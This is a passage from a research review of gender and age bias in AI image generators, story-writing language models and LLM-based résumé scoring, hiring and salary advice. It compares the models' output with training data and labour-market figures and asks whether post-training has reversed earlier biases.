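The last column of the table complicates the idea that the generators exaggerate occupational stereotypes. In Gupta and Brown's workforce figures, women's share of an occupation is on average 31 percentage points away from 50%. The pictures are therefore about as lopsided as the real jobs, but they lean towards men, while many of the jobs lean towards women. Men appeared in 57.6% of the pictures of historically female occupations. About 92% of US hair stylists are women, compared with 31% of those that the XL version drew. Women make up 74% of teachers in the workforce,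 but only 17% of those in pictures from version 2.1. This looks more like the male default that Bailey and colleagues found in web text than an exaggeration of occupational stereotypes.

Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace against a person's judgement on only 50 pictures, and the two agreed on 48. Errors at that rate are too few to explain gaps of 20 to 30 points. A bigger limitation is that the researchers lacked the hardware to run Stable Diffusion 3.5 or later. They ran a small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 pictures for each of five occupations. Men were 80% of its programmers, compared with 97% to 100% for the Stable Diffusion versions, but all of its construction workers were men.

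The male lean also doesn't appear in all image generators. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) found that two versions of Stable Diffusion favoured men, while OpenAI's DALL-E showed more women than men in most of the cases tested. Meta's Emu was more balanced. Gender results from one generator are therefore a poor guide to the others.

### Ages in generated pictures and videos

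For age, the generators agree much more closely. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It used four generators (Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 3.5, FLUX.1 and PixArt-Σ) to make realistic photographs of a man and a woman working in each of 20 occupations. These generators turn random noise into a picture step by step. Both pictures in a pair started from the same noise, so only the word for the person's gender differed. No prompt mentioned age, and software estimated it from the finished pictures.

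Chakraborty and colleagues found that generated women looked younger than generated men in 79 of the 80 combinations of generator and occupation, with average gaps of 1.8 to 9.1 years. The women also looked younger in plain portraits with no occupation, so the jobs alone cannot explain the gap. The study did not compare the generated women with the workforce or with training pictures. Celebrity photographs with known ages show gaps of 3.27 to 6.5 years, which fall within the range for generated images. Based on size alone, the generators could be reproducing the skew in online pictures, and their output does not show that they have increased it.

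The link with pay is more suggestive. In three of the generators, the age gap was wider in better-paid occupations, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.65 in magnitude. They made women lawyers, doctors and executives look especially young. In Google Images, the correlation between earnings and the age gap was only 0.11. These results are not directly comparable, however, because Chakraborty and colleagues tested only 20 occupations and averaged 50 matched pairs for each, which removes much of the random variation present in the Google results. The stronger correlation in the generators may be due to the cleaner test as much as to a stronger bias.

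Commercial generators show a similar difference. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports signs of ageing, such as wrinkles, in 29.8% of the pictures of male professionals made by DALL-E 3 and Ideogram, and in 15.6% of those of female professionals. Ideogram's gap was wider, at over 44% of men and 19% of women. DALL-E 3 gave nearly everyone smooth skin, and only about one in five of its men showed any sign of age.

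Image models also produce few older people of either sex when the prompt gives no gender. For *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 faces with each of eight image models by requesting a photorealistic portrait of "a person". They estimated age and gender with a classifier and compared the results with United Nations figures for the 2024 world population.

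| Model | Developed by | Women | Aged 40 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | Western group | 36.0% | 21.5% |
| Proteus | Western group | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Western group | 17.2% | 2.6% |
| SANA | Western group | 95.1% | 0% |
| Hunyuan | Chinese group | 82.2% | 5.1% |
| Qwen | Chinese group | 12.7% | 17.9% |
| Kolors | Chinese group | 46.2% | 7.0% |
| Wan2.1 | Chinese group | 47.2% | 1.9% |
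| *World population* | | *49.7%* | *37.3%* |

The share of women ranged from almost none to almost all, and the models did not consistently over- or underrepresent them. But every model produced too few people aged 40 or over. On average, they made up 8% of the faces, less than a quarter of their share of the world's population. In six of the models, more than 80% of the faces were of people aged 20 to 39. The world's population is a rough benchmark for portraits because it includes many children, but leaving them out would raise the benchmark's share of people aged 40 or over and make the shortfall larger.

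Wei and colleagues also looked at combinations of age, gender and race. Of the eight rarest, each below 0.1% of faces on average, seven involved people aged 60 or over and five involved women. The classifier often put a face in a neighbouring age group, but it was comparatively accurate for people over 60, so classification errors are unlikely to explain why they were nearly absent.

Prompts for negative emotions such as sadness and fear shifted the faces the models generated towards middle-aged men.

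Research on generated video has concentrated on gender and race. *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2025) reports that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, often matched women and men with stereotypical professions. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) covers 17 occupations and finds that the gender and race associations in Sora's videos mirror the real workforce. The second result fits the view that models reflect the labour market better than the view that they add to the distortion. Neither finding concerns people's ages.

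### Ageing in generated stories

Language models also favour the young when they invent characters. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 594 short stories by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 on 22 everyday topics, such as online banking, making friends and career growth. For each topic, the researchers asked each model three times for a 500-word story "for a person", three times for one "for a younger adult" and three times for one "for an older adult". They compared the three sets of stories with one another, not with population figures or training data.

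One test used text embeddings to see which set the age-neutral stories resembled. For a neutral story with embedding *n*, the researchers calculated

$$\text{lean} = \cos(n, \bar{y}) - \cos(n, \bar{o})$$

Here *ȳ* and *ō* are the average embeddings of the same model's younger-adult and older-adult stories on the same topic, and cos is the cosine similarity between each average and the neutral story's embedding. A positive lean means the neutral story is closer to the stories about younger adults. The lean averaged 0.043 and was positive for 21 of the 22 topics, with only current politics leaning older.

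The characters' ages are easier to interpret than a lean of 0.043. The researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, record or estimate the age of each main character. The median was 30 in the neutral stories, 23 in the younger-adult stories and 72 in the older-adult stories. Of the 198 neutral stories, only 6% had a main character aged 40 to 59. Another 15 had one aged 60 or over, and Gemini wrote all 15.

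About 86% of the main characters in the neutral stories were under 40. About 46% of US adults are 50 or over, so any reasonable population benchmark would show a large shortfall of older characters. Only 24% of the neutral stories stated an age, so the coding model's estimates for the rest could be biased, but the median stated age was also 30. The requests were also ambiguous, since a story "for an older adult" could mean one for an older reader. That matters less for the neutral stories, whose requests specified no age for the reader or the character.

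The stories often portrayed older adults as needing help. Someone younger helped the main character in about 55% of the stories about older adults, while someone older helped in 30% of the stories about younger adults. Older characters solved the central problem themselves in 46% of their stories, compared with 57% for younger characters, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the difference came from Llama's stories, where the figures were 33% for older characters and 64% for younger ones. Even favourable portrayals could treat older characters' ability as surprising, as when Margaret, the character in the paper's title, wants a new career "despite her age".

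Sojib and colleagues did not code the characters' gender, so the study cannot show whether the women were younger than the men. However, Gemini gave the name Arthur to 64 of the 66 main characters in its stories about older adults, so very few of them could have been older women.

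## The case that models mostly mirror their data and the labour market

Women make up about 92% of US hair stylists and 20% of software developers, so a model that links the first job with women and the second with men has learned something true. The view that models mostly reflect the world starts from cases like these, and it can draw on the work of the psychologist Lee Jussim and his colleagues, who have long argued that researchers often assume stereotypes are false without checking. When psychologists compare people's beliefs about groups with census figures or school records, the beliefs often match real differences fairly well, and people understate some differences while overstating others. If the generalisations people write on web pages are similarly accurate, a model could learn them without exaggerating anything.

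Jussim and colleagues distinguish between how well guesses correlate with reality and how close they are to it. Someone might guess that women hold 10%, 50% and 90% of the jobs in three occupations where the true figures are 30%, 50% and 70%. The guesses correlate perfectly with reality, but two of them are wrong by 20 percentage points. Many studies of models report a correlation, which can be high even when the model exaggerates every difference between occupations.

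The way language models learn also gives a reason to expect reflection. In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the training program calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is larger when the model gave the actual word a low probability. Suppose that a certain phrase about a nurse continues with "she" 90% of the time and "he" the other 10%. If the model gives "she" a probability of *q*, and "he" the rest, its average loss is

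$$L(q) = -0.9\ln q - 0.1\ln(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest, at about 0.33, when *q* is 0.9. It rises to 0.47 if the model exaggerates and gives "she" a probability of 0.99, and to 0.69 if the model treats the two words as equally likely. Training therefore pushes the probabilities towards the proportions in the text. This argument covers only the probabilities from pretraining. A chatbot's answers also depend on post-training and on how a program picks words from those probabilities.

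### Hiring scores that follow the job market

An early test found roughly the pattern this view predicts. *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023) compared the jobs that ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA recommended to men and women with US labour statistics for 2021. Where men were overrepresented in an occupation, ChatGPT often recommended it more to men than to women. LLaMA mostly did the same, although it slightly favoured women for police officer and engineer. Both models understated the real gender pay gap, and ChatGPT's salary estimates for women and men were almost equal.

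The main recent evidence is *Automating inequality?*, a study from Bocconi University in Milan published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 16 November 2026. It covers two stages of a job application where people may use a model, when an applicant writes a résumé and when an employer scores it. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, the six models studied were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Grok 4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

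The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, or 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers randomly varied the applicant's gender and kept the rest of the request the same. They then had models score the applicants' suitability and suggest a salary.

| What the models produced | Occupations | Result for women compared with men |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability score | Under 10% women | About 2.7% lower |
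| Suitability score | Over 80% women | Higher by about the same amount |
| Suitability score | All 98 | Almost no difference |
| Chance of passing the first screening | Under 10% women | 4.8 percentage points lower |
| Suggested salary, with gender stated | All 98 | 1.6% lower, or $79 on $5,000 a month |
| Suggested salary, with gender stated | Widest pay gaps between men and women | Up to about $186 a month lower |

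The penalties for women in male-dominated jobs and for men in female-dominated ones cancel out, so the average score hides the pattern. Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, told SMC España that the models mirror the labour market. He thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. An audit that happened to include many male-dominated jobs would find a bias against women, while an audit of nurses and primary school teachers would find a bias against men.

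A 2.7% difference in scores can have a larger effect when an employer uses a cut-off. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 80, a woman who would have scored 81 without the penalty scores 78.8 and misses the interview. The same happens to any woman who would have scored between 80 and about 82.2, so the number who miss out depends on how many fall in that range. In the researchers' simulation of hiring, about five fewer women than men out of every hundred passed the first screening in the most male-dominated occupations.

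Unlike the gap in scores, the gap in suggested salaries does not cancel out across occupations. The same is true of the labour market, where men earn more than women in most occupations. Carrasco Farré describes the models' 1.6% gap as far below the real one, so the models understated the market's pay inequality.

#### Wording and gender labels

The PNAS study found that the scores differed both because the models wrote weaker résumés for women and because they marked women down for the same résumé. When the researchers changed only the stated gender on a finished résumé, its score changed. Résumés written for women more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which seldom lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a classifier could still tell 81% of the time whether a model had written a résumé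 for a woman or a man.

That 81% could be another case of reflection, because real résumés also contain clues to the applicant's gender. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* describes written language as the richest of those clues in a job search. *The Resume Paradox* (2023) measured language differences across millions of résumés from US workers and found that greater differences went with smaller pay gaps, so distinctive wording is not always a sign of disadvantage. Researchers could test whether the models exaggerate the difference by running the same classifier on résumés that people wrote for the same occupations. If it also identified the writer's gender 81% of the time there, that would indicate the models had not exaggerated it.

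#### How far the pattern holds

The symmetry of the scores is the best evidence that models mirror their data and the labour market, and a separate study in Mexico found a similar pattern. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026), in *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, created 2,350 CVs for each of six occupations, using common Mexican names and employers. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, score each CV from 1 to 10, then changed only the first name and stated gender and had the model score it again. Truck drivers scored higher as men, while nurses and primary school teachers scored higher as women. Software developers tended to score lower as women.

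The exception was chief financial officer, a senior job that men dominate, where GPT-4o gave women higher scores. A model that simply mirrored the workforce would have favoured men. In the PNAS study, when the researchers signalled gender through a name instead of stating it, five of the six models still suggested lower salaries for women in occupations with wide pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite.

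*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) is even harder to reconcile with the view that models mostly mirror their data and the labour market. Given identical résumés, the models it tested rated women as more qualified than men and were up to three times as likely to hire them. Yet they recommended paying women less, with some models offering about 89 cents for each dollar offered to a man. The pay gap resembles the one in the labour market, but the make-up of the workforce doesn't obviously explain a preference for women over equally qualified men.

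The PNAS researchers registered their plans before the experiment, which makes it harder to choose the most striking outcome afterwards. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), the registry entry, lists gender differences in the generated CVs and in screening rates as the main outcomes. The detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the researchers also planned in advance to group occupations by their share of women. The similar result in Mexico makes it less likely that this grouping produced the pattern by chance.

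The study compares the models' scores with the labour market, not with their training data, so it supports the claim that the models mirror the market, mainly in the direction of their scores rather than their size. Women's share of the jobs in an occupation does not convert naturally into points on a suitability scale, so nobody can say that a 2.7% penalty is the "right" size for a job with 10% women.

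### The bias amplification paradox

Testing whether a model mirrors its data requires access to that data, which is why Seshadri and colleagues studied Stable Diffusion. They asked why a model would exaggerate a skew in its data when training rewards it for fitting that data. They call this the bias amplification paradox, and argue that much of the apparent amplification comes from comparing unlike things.

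They chose 62 occupations, wrote four short prompts for each, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 images per prompt. They also randomly sampled 500 training images whose captions mentioned the occupation. By the amplification formula given earlier, the generated images were on average 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training images.

But about 60% of the captions revealed the gender of the person in the picture, whereas none of the prompts did. Captions were also more likely to reveal gender when it was unusual for the job. Among training pictures of mechanics, 68% of the captions for women revealed the person's gender, compared with 30% of those for men.

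Suppose a collection has 100 pictures of mechanics, 20 of women and 80 of men. Leaving out every picture whose caption reveals gender removes about 14 of the 20 women but only 24 of the 80 men. That leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so women's share falls from 20% to 10%. A model that drew 10% women when asked for "a mechanic" would seem to have halved women's share, but it would match the pictures whose captions most resemble the request.

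The engineers in the earlier example show the same split. Women were 40% of the engineers whose captions revealed gender, but about 10% of the rest.

Some captions also used the occupation's name in a different sense from the prompt. Some with the word "president" described the heads of companies, a basketball team or a local business association. When prompted for a president, the model seemed to draw national leaders, often of the United States. The researchers therefore used text embeddings to find the 500 captions most similar to each prompt, which brought in pictures of national leaders.

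| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | The four short prompts | 12.57 points |
| Only those that do not reveal gender | The four short prompts | 8.66 points |
| The 500 most similar to the prompt | The four short prompts | 6.76 points |
| Similar to the prompt and not revealing gender | The four short prompts | 4.35 points |
| Any that mention the occupation | The same captions, word for word | 0.68 points |
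| Only those that do not reveal gender | The same captions, word for word | 2.05 points |

Matching the captions more closely to the prompts removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and those for version 1.5 were similar.

The figure of 0.68 makes the model seem to mirror its data more closely than it does, because many of those captions specified a gender, which the model drew about 98% of the time. The 2.05 in the last row is a fairer estimate because no gender was specified, and it is still much smaller than 12.57.

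The remaining 4.35 points vary by prompt, with 1.11 for "A photo of the face of" someone in the occupation and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of" them. Only the second figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Small changes in wording can also reverse the skew. Most of the attorneys were men when the prompt asked for a portrait photo, but most were women when it asked for an attorney at work. An audit that uses only one prompt may therefore measure the effect of that prompt more than the model's general tendency.

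Part of the remainder may also come from CLIP, a separate model that Stable Diffusion uses to turn the prompt into numbers. CLIP's training data is not public, so the researchers could not isolate its contribution.

Seshadri and colleagues make a good case that the first estimate was too high, but their explanation does not change what users see. Few people write prompts in the style of web captions. Someone who asks for a picture of an engineer gets a woman 10% of the time, even though a quarter of the engineers in the training pictures are women. It matters more to developers whether the model exaggerated the skew in the whole collection or faithfully reproduced the most lopsided part of it, because rewriting captions might reduce a skew that comes from them.

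Their 2023 study covers only two early versions of one image generator, so it does not show that later generators, or chatbots, reflect their data equally closely. Van der Linden and colleagues found that some language models gave every worker in a typical occupation the same gender, which mismatched captions cannot explain.

### How much of the skew the training data predicts

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used a much larger part of the data. LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web, which developers have used to train CLIP and other image models. The researchers used software to find people in the pictures and a classifier to label their apparent gender, labelling nearly 200 million people in 107.5 million pictures. When two human annotators checked a sample, the classifier had never confused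 a woman with a man, although it sometimes assigned a gender when the annotators thought the picture was unclear.

About 42% of the labelled people were men and 35% were women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Girrbach and colleagues think this imbalance explains why CLIP models treat men as the default. But men made up only about 55% of the people whose gender the classifier could identify. When Gupta and Brown used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of 20 occupations, about 76% of the people were men. The overall imbalance is too small to explain that figure by itself, though the gender mix in training pictures of those occupations could be more uneven.

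The researchers then tested whether a word's gender skew in the data predicts its skew in a model. For each social category, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they gathered pictures that showed only women or only men and had the word in their captions. They measured the data's skew as the share of these pictures that showed women. They used 2,261 categories from Guilbeault and colleagues' work on gender in online images and 356 words from another list, leaving out any that appeared fewer than 100 times.

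For CLIP, they measured whether each word was closer to pictures of women or of men. For Stable Diffusion, they generated 100 pictures of each category and counted the women. They then fitted a straight line to predict the model's skew from the data's skew, and calculated R², the share of the variation between categories that the line explains.

For one CLIP model and the categories from Guilbeault and colleagues, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which pictures the researchers used to represent women and men. For two early versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. Girrbach and colleagues say that simple co-occurrence, meaning how often a word appears with pictures of each gender, predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in these models. They attribute the rest to indirect effects of the data or to amplification. A word can pick up a skew indirectly if it often appears beside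 another word linked with women or men.

These results strongly support the idea that the skew comes largely from the data, but a high R² does not show that the models reproduce the skew at its original size. Suppose that women appear in 40%, 50% and 60% of the training pictures for three occupations, and in 20%, 50% and 80% of the generated ones. A straight line predicts the generated figures perfectly, so R² is 1, even though the model has added 20 points of skew to two of the three occupations.

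The unexplained 30–40% can't be used as an estimate of amplification either, because it also includes random variation and any labelling errors. The Stable Diffusion result also depends on an assumption about the training data. Those versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection, which the researchers assumed had a similar mix of pictures to LAION-400M.

### The harm a faithful mirror can do

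Even a model that mirrored the labour market exactly could treat applicants unfairly. Women's share of electricians describes who holds the job, not how well a particular woman would do it. An applicant's relevant training and experience are much better evidence about her than the average for her gender, and Jussim's argument about the accuracy of beliefs about groups gives no reason to ignore that evidence. A model that lowers her score when only the gender on her résumé changes is using a group average that adds nothing useful to her qualifications.

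Such a model could also preserve the pattern it learned. If women are less likely to pass the first screening for jobs where they are rare, they will tend to stay rare there. Men face the same obstacle in nursing and primary teaching. Carrasco Farré argues that small differences matter because software may apply them automatically to thousands or millions of applications.

Pay advice can do harm more directly, since applicants may treat a model's figure as an objective estimate of their worth. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) asked four models for salary advice for equally qualified women and men. In 80,000 requests that signalled gender only through a name, all four recommended a higher target for men. The gap ranged from a slight 0.14 to a moderate 0.56 of a standard deviation, depending on the model. In 6,000 further requests that stated the applicant's gender, men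 received higher recommendations in every combination of occupation and age tested. The models also advised men to consider a wider range of acceptable offers.

A woman who follows such advice might ask for less than an equally qualified man before the employer has made any decision. The $79 a month in the PNAS study would add up to almost $950 a year. However, the study did not follow real applicants, and Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that it did not measure lost wages or real hiring decisions. The study's tests were also limited to English and the US labour market.

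### Age differences that the workforce lacks

The argument that models mirror the labour market is much weaker for age than for gender. The US workforce has almost no overall age gap between women and men, so ChatGPT was not reproducing a general pattern when it made women younger than men in the same occupations. Women are older than men in some kinds of work and younger in others, and a model that followed the market would show both differences.

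A model could still be reflecting its training data, because online pictures and text already link women with youth. Neither Seshadri and colleagues nor Girrbach and colleagues labelled people's ages, so their results cannot show how much of the age skew comes from the data. In the LAION-400M study, the researchers had a model describe each person in the pictures, then looked for the topics most closely associated with each combination of gender and ethnicity. Ageing was among the main topics for White men, while those for White women included pregnancy and beauty pageants. This hints that some of the skew comes from the data, although the model's own associations may have influenced its descriptions.

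Cruz and colleagues tested the effect of age directly by changing only the age on a CV. GPT-4o gave older applicants slightly lower scores for technical and physically demanding jobs and slightly higher scores for caring jobs. This looks like a common stereotype about older workers, but it is hard to interpret because every applicant had between five and seven years of experience. That is ordinary for a 30-year-old but would raise questions about the missing decades for a 60-year-old.

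## The case that later training has reversed the bias

Several large hiring audits have found that language models prefer women, even for jobs that men mostly hold. A model that mirrored the labour market would prefer men for those jobs, and a model that exaggerated stereotypes would do so more strongly. The usual explanation is post-training, in which developers train models to avoid sexist answers. That training may also lead models to favour women in hiring decisions, where a fair model would ignore gender.

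There is good evidence that many recent models prefer women, and some direct evidence that post-training strengthens this preference. It is less clear that later training reversed an earlier bias, because the evidence of an earlier preference for men comes mainly from one model.

### Results by year of release

That model is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. Gao and colleagues included it in their paired audit, which tested 13 models for gender bias using 48,048 pairs of applicants for entry-level jobs. GPT-3.5 Turbo offered a phone interview only to the man in 1,750 pairs and only to the woman in 827. The difference of 923 pairs gave men an advantage of 1.92 percentage points.

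Of the 12 newer models, ten favoured women and two showed no clear gap. The table gives the results for nine of the 13 models.

| Model | Released | Applicants offered an interview | Men's rate minus women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | May 2023 | 91% | +1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | March 2024 | 25% | −5.80 points |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | July 2024 | 57% | −1.85 points |
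| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | July 2024 | 35% | −0.84 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | June 2025 | 45% | −0.03 points (no clear gap) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | August 2025 | 46% | −2.12 points |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | February 2026 | 49% | −0.63 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | March 2026 | 81% | +0.11 points (no clear gap) |
| GLM-5.1 (Zhipu) | April 2026 | 65% | −0.67 points |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, offering interviews to about 28% of the women and 22% of the men. This gap matters more because the model rejected most applicants. In nine of the 12 newer models, however, the gap was less than one percentage point in either direction, at most about half the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

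The preference for women also shrank within two companies' model families. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured them by only 0.41. OpenAI's small models went from favouring men to favouring women and then to no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first pushed models past equal treatment and then brought them closer to it as the methods improved. DeepSeek's 2.12-point gap in 2025 doesn't fit a steady decline, but their explanation is plausible for the other two companies.

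The results for race changed direction too. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured applicants with distinctively White names by 2.12 points, while most later models favoured those with distinctively Black names. The researchers think the same training may have caused both changes. Among the newer models, though, the two preferences do not match closely. For example, Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap but no clear racial gap.

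In this audit, Gao and colleagues give a human benchmark for race but not for gender. The benchmark, an earlier field experiment at 108 large US companies, found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of White names, slightly smaller than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

Comparing models by release date also can't isolate the effect of post-training. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only 2023 model in the audit, and most of the newer models come from other developers, which used different pretraining data. A better test would compare the same model before and after post-training.

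### The same models before and after post-training

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) made that comparison for ten pairs of models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*. The full study covered 29 models, including nine base models that had only been through pretraining, and 177 occupations that make up nearly half of US employment.

The researchers used a US Department of Labor database of job requirements to create 100 candidates for each occupation. They made eight versions of each candidate's résumé, identical except for a short block stating the person's gender, race and disability status. The models then had to choose between two candidates, who also differed in qualifications. Each model made 70,800 such choices.

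With the qualifications varying, the researchers could estimate how much weight a model gave to each fact about a candidate. In simplified form, their equation is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose } i)}{P(\text{choose } j)} = \beta\,(F_i - F_j) + \text{qualifications} + \text{race} + \text{disability} + \text{order}$$

Here *F* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and *β* is the weight on gender. For the post-trained models, *β* was 0.119, which gives odds of *e*^0.119, or about 1.13 to 1, in favor of the woman. Wang and colleagues report this as women being selected 13% more often than identical men. In 100 choices between a woman and a man with the same qualifications, the models would pick the woman about 53 times. The effect was about as large as that of an extra year of education.

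In the ten matched pairs, post-training increased the weight on gender by 396%, to about five times its original size. The original weight was so small that the woman would have won about 50.6 of every 100 such choices before post-training and about 53.2 afterwards.

The base models were also poor at the task, choosing almost without regard to qualifications, as one might expect of models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. Post-training made the weights on qualifications 3.4 to 4.5 times as large, and the weight on gender grew only somewhat more. Much of the 396% increase may therefore reflect models learning to tell candidates apart at all, with a smaller part specific to gender.

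The base models already leaned slightly towards women, so in these models post-training strengthened that preference rather than reversing one for men. This is some evidence against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that the bias in GPT-3.5 Turbo came from pretraining. It isn't conclusive, because nobody tested GPT-3.5 Turbo without its post-training.

#### Comparison with human employers

For a human benchmark, Wang and colleagues used a review of 169 experiments from 2005 to 2020, in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers. On average, women received 4% more positive responses than equally qualified men. The models' 13% preference for women is larger.

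However, the two percentages measure different things. Employers in these experiments could respond to both applicants or to neither, while the models had to choose one, which can turn a very slight preference into a visible gap. The models also saw each candidate's gender stated explicitly, whereas applications in field experiments usually signal it only through a name.

The models' preference for women was stronger in better-paid occupations, and post-training introduced that pattern. This is hard to explain as a reflection of the labour market, where men hold more of the best-paid jobs. But post-training also introduced a penalty for women whose résumés listed no work experience.

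#### What the post-training data contains

Post-training benefited Black candidates but worsened the penalty for candidates with a disability, who were selected 6% less often than identical candidates without one. Wang and colleagues looked for a reason in the training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose data is fully public. Of the 110,295 example conversations about safety they examined, 5.8% mentioned gender and 4.6% mentioned disability. Conversations that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender.

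The evidence suggests that a model treats a group more favourably when its training examples defend that group more often. But this evidence covers only one model family and three groups, and it does not fully fit the pattern. Olmo's data contained more arguments for racial equality than for gender equality, yet women gained more than Black candidates across all the models. The researchers did not count conversations about age or test the effect of age on hiring.

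### Scores and side-by-side choices

The result of the largest of these experiments doesn't fit a simple reversal. An, Huang, Lin and Tai published it in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 and summarised it in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They created about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomly assigned education, experience and skills, and added names that signalled gender and race. Five models scored each résumé from 0 to 100. Because the qualifications were random, any consistent difference between groups had to come from the names.

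All five models scored women higher than men. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favoured men in the audit by Gao and colleagues, gave women 0.45 points more. Gao's team asked for a yes or no rather than a score, and the two teams may have used different versions of the model. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model that favoured men in Gao's audit, so the case for a reversal depends on a result that the other test did not reproduce.

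An and colleagues estimated applicants' chances of advancing if an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants. Compared with White men's, the chance would be 1.4 percentage points higher for White women, 1.7 points higher for Black women and 1.4 points lower for Black men. If the model had simply learned to favour disadvantaged groups, Black men would not have had the lowest chance.

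The preference for women appeared in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. This conflicts with the Bocconi study, in which models gave women lower scores in occupations where few women work. An and colleagues describe the models' biases as markedly different from those that earlier studies found in human employers, but they did not have recruiters score the same résumés.

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose the better of two CVs for a job, one with a man's name and the other with a woman's. He then swapped the names and asked again. With 70 professions and ten job descriptions for each, this produced about 30,700 usable decisions.

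The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women. The combined results also favoured women in every profession, although the difference for carpenters could be due to chance. When the CVs also stated the candidate's gender, women's share rose to 58.9%. The gap disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label the man received.

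Rozado also had the models rate each CV alone, from 1 to 10. Women's average advantage was then negligible, at 0.09 of a standard deviation, and no single model showed a significant gap. The preference for women therefore appeared clearly only when a model had to pick between two similar people. Even then, the order of the CVs mattered more than gender, with the models choosing the first candidate 63.5% of the time and the woman 56.9% of the time.

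The models also favoured women more strongly in professions where more women work, with a correlation of 0.48. This fits the view that models mirror the labour market, since they seem to have learned who holds which job, but they also preferred women across professions. Rozado did not test human recruiters, and he leaves open whether the preference comes from pretraining, post-training or something else.

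A fair model should have no preference between equally qualified candidates, or should decline to choose. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that models did not reliably decline when candidates were equally qualified. They selected groups at different rates, and only occasionally favoured historically marginalised ones. Many also failed to consistently pick the more qualified candidate when there was one, which is a more basic problem for an employer than a small gender gap.

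Some researchers have found the opposite preference in recent models. *Open source AI hiring bots favor men* (Claburn, 2025) describes a study in which open-source models recommended men more often than women, especially for high-paying jobs. Differences in method may explain part of this disagreement, as they do for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It would still be wrong to say that all current models favour women.

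Where a preference for women does exist, it is still unfair, because a man who loses an interview over his name has been treated unequally regardless of what an earlier model would have done. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models* describes an audit in which researchers changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts. They warned that the gaps might come from overcorrection in post-training.

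### Tests of age preference

If post-training has also reversed age bias, current models should favour older applicants. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether they do, but neither had models judge applicants.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, asked ten models whether they agreed with each of two opposite statements. The first was "Organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers", and the second swapped the two groups. Each model responded 360 times to each statement, across 12 languages. The researchers scored the answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement, reversed the signs for the second statement and averaged all the scores. A negative average means a model leans towards older workers.

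Nine of the ten models had negative averages. The exception, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Flash, scored 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the leanings were weak, with six of the nine between −0.09 and −0.28. The strongest was −0.77, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Even a negative average doesn't necessarily mean that a model prefers older workers. GPT-5.2 scored −1.47 on the first statement, so it clearly rejected the claim that younger workers are better. It scored 0.91 on the second after the change of sign. Under Guey and colleagues' scoring rule, this means it disagreed with that statement too, although they describe the score as mild agreement that older workers are better. The two scores average −0.28.

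Eight of the ten models rejected both statements in this way. Gemini 3 Flash was almost neutral on the second, and only Llama 4 Maverick agreed with it. The better reading is that most models reject any general claim that one age group makes better workers, but reject the claim favouring the young more firmly.

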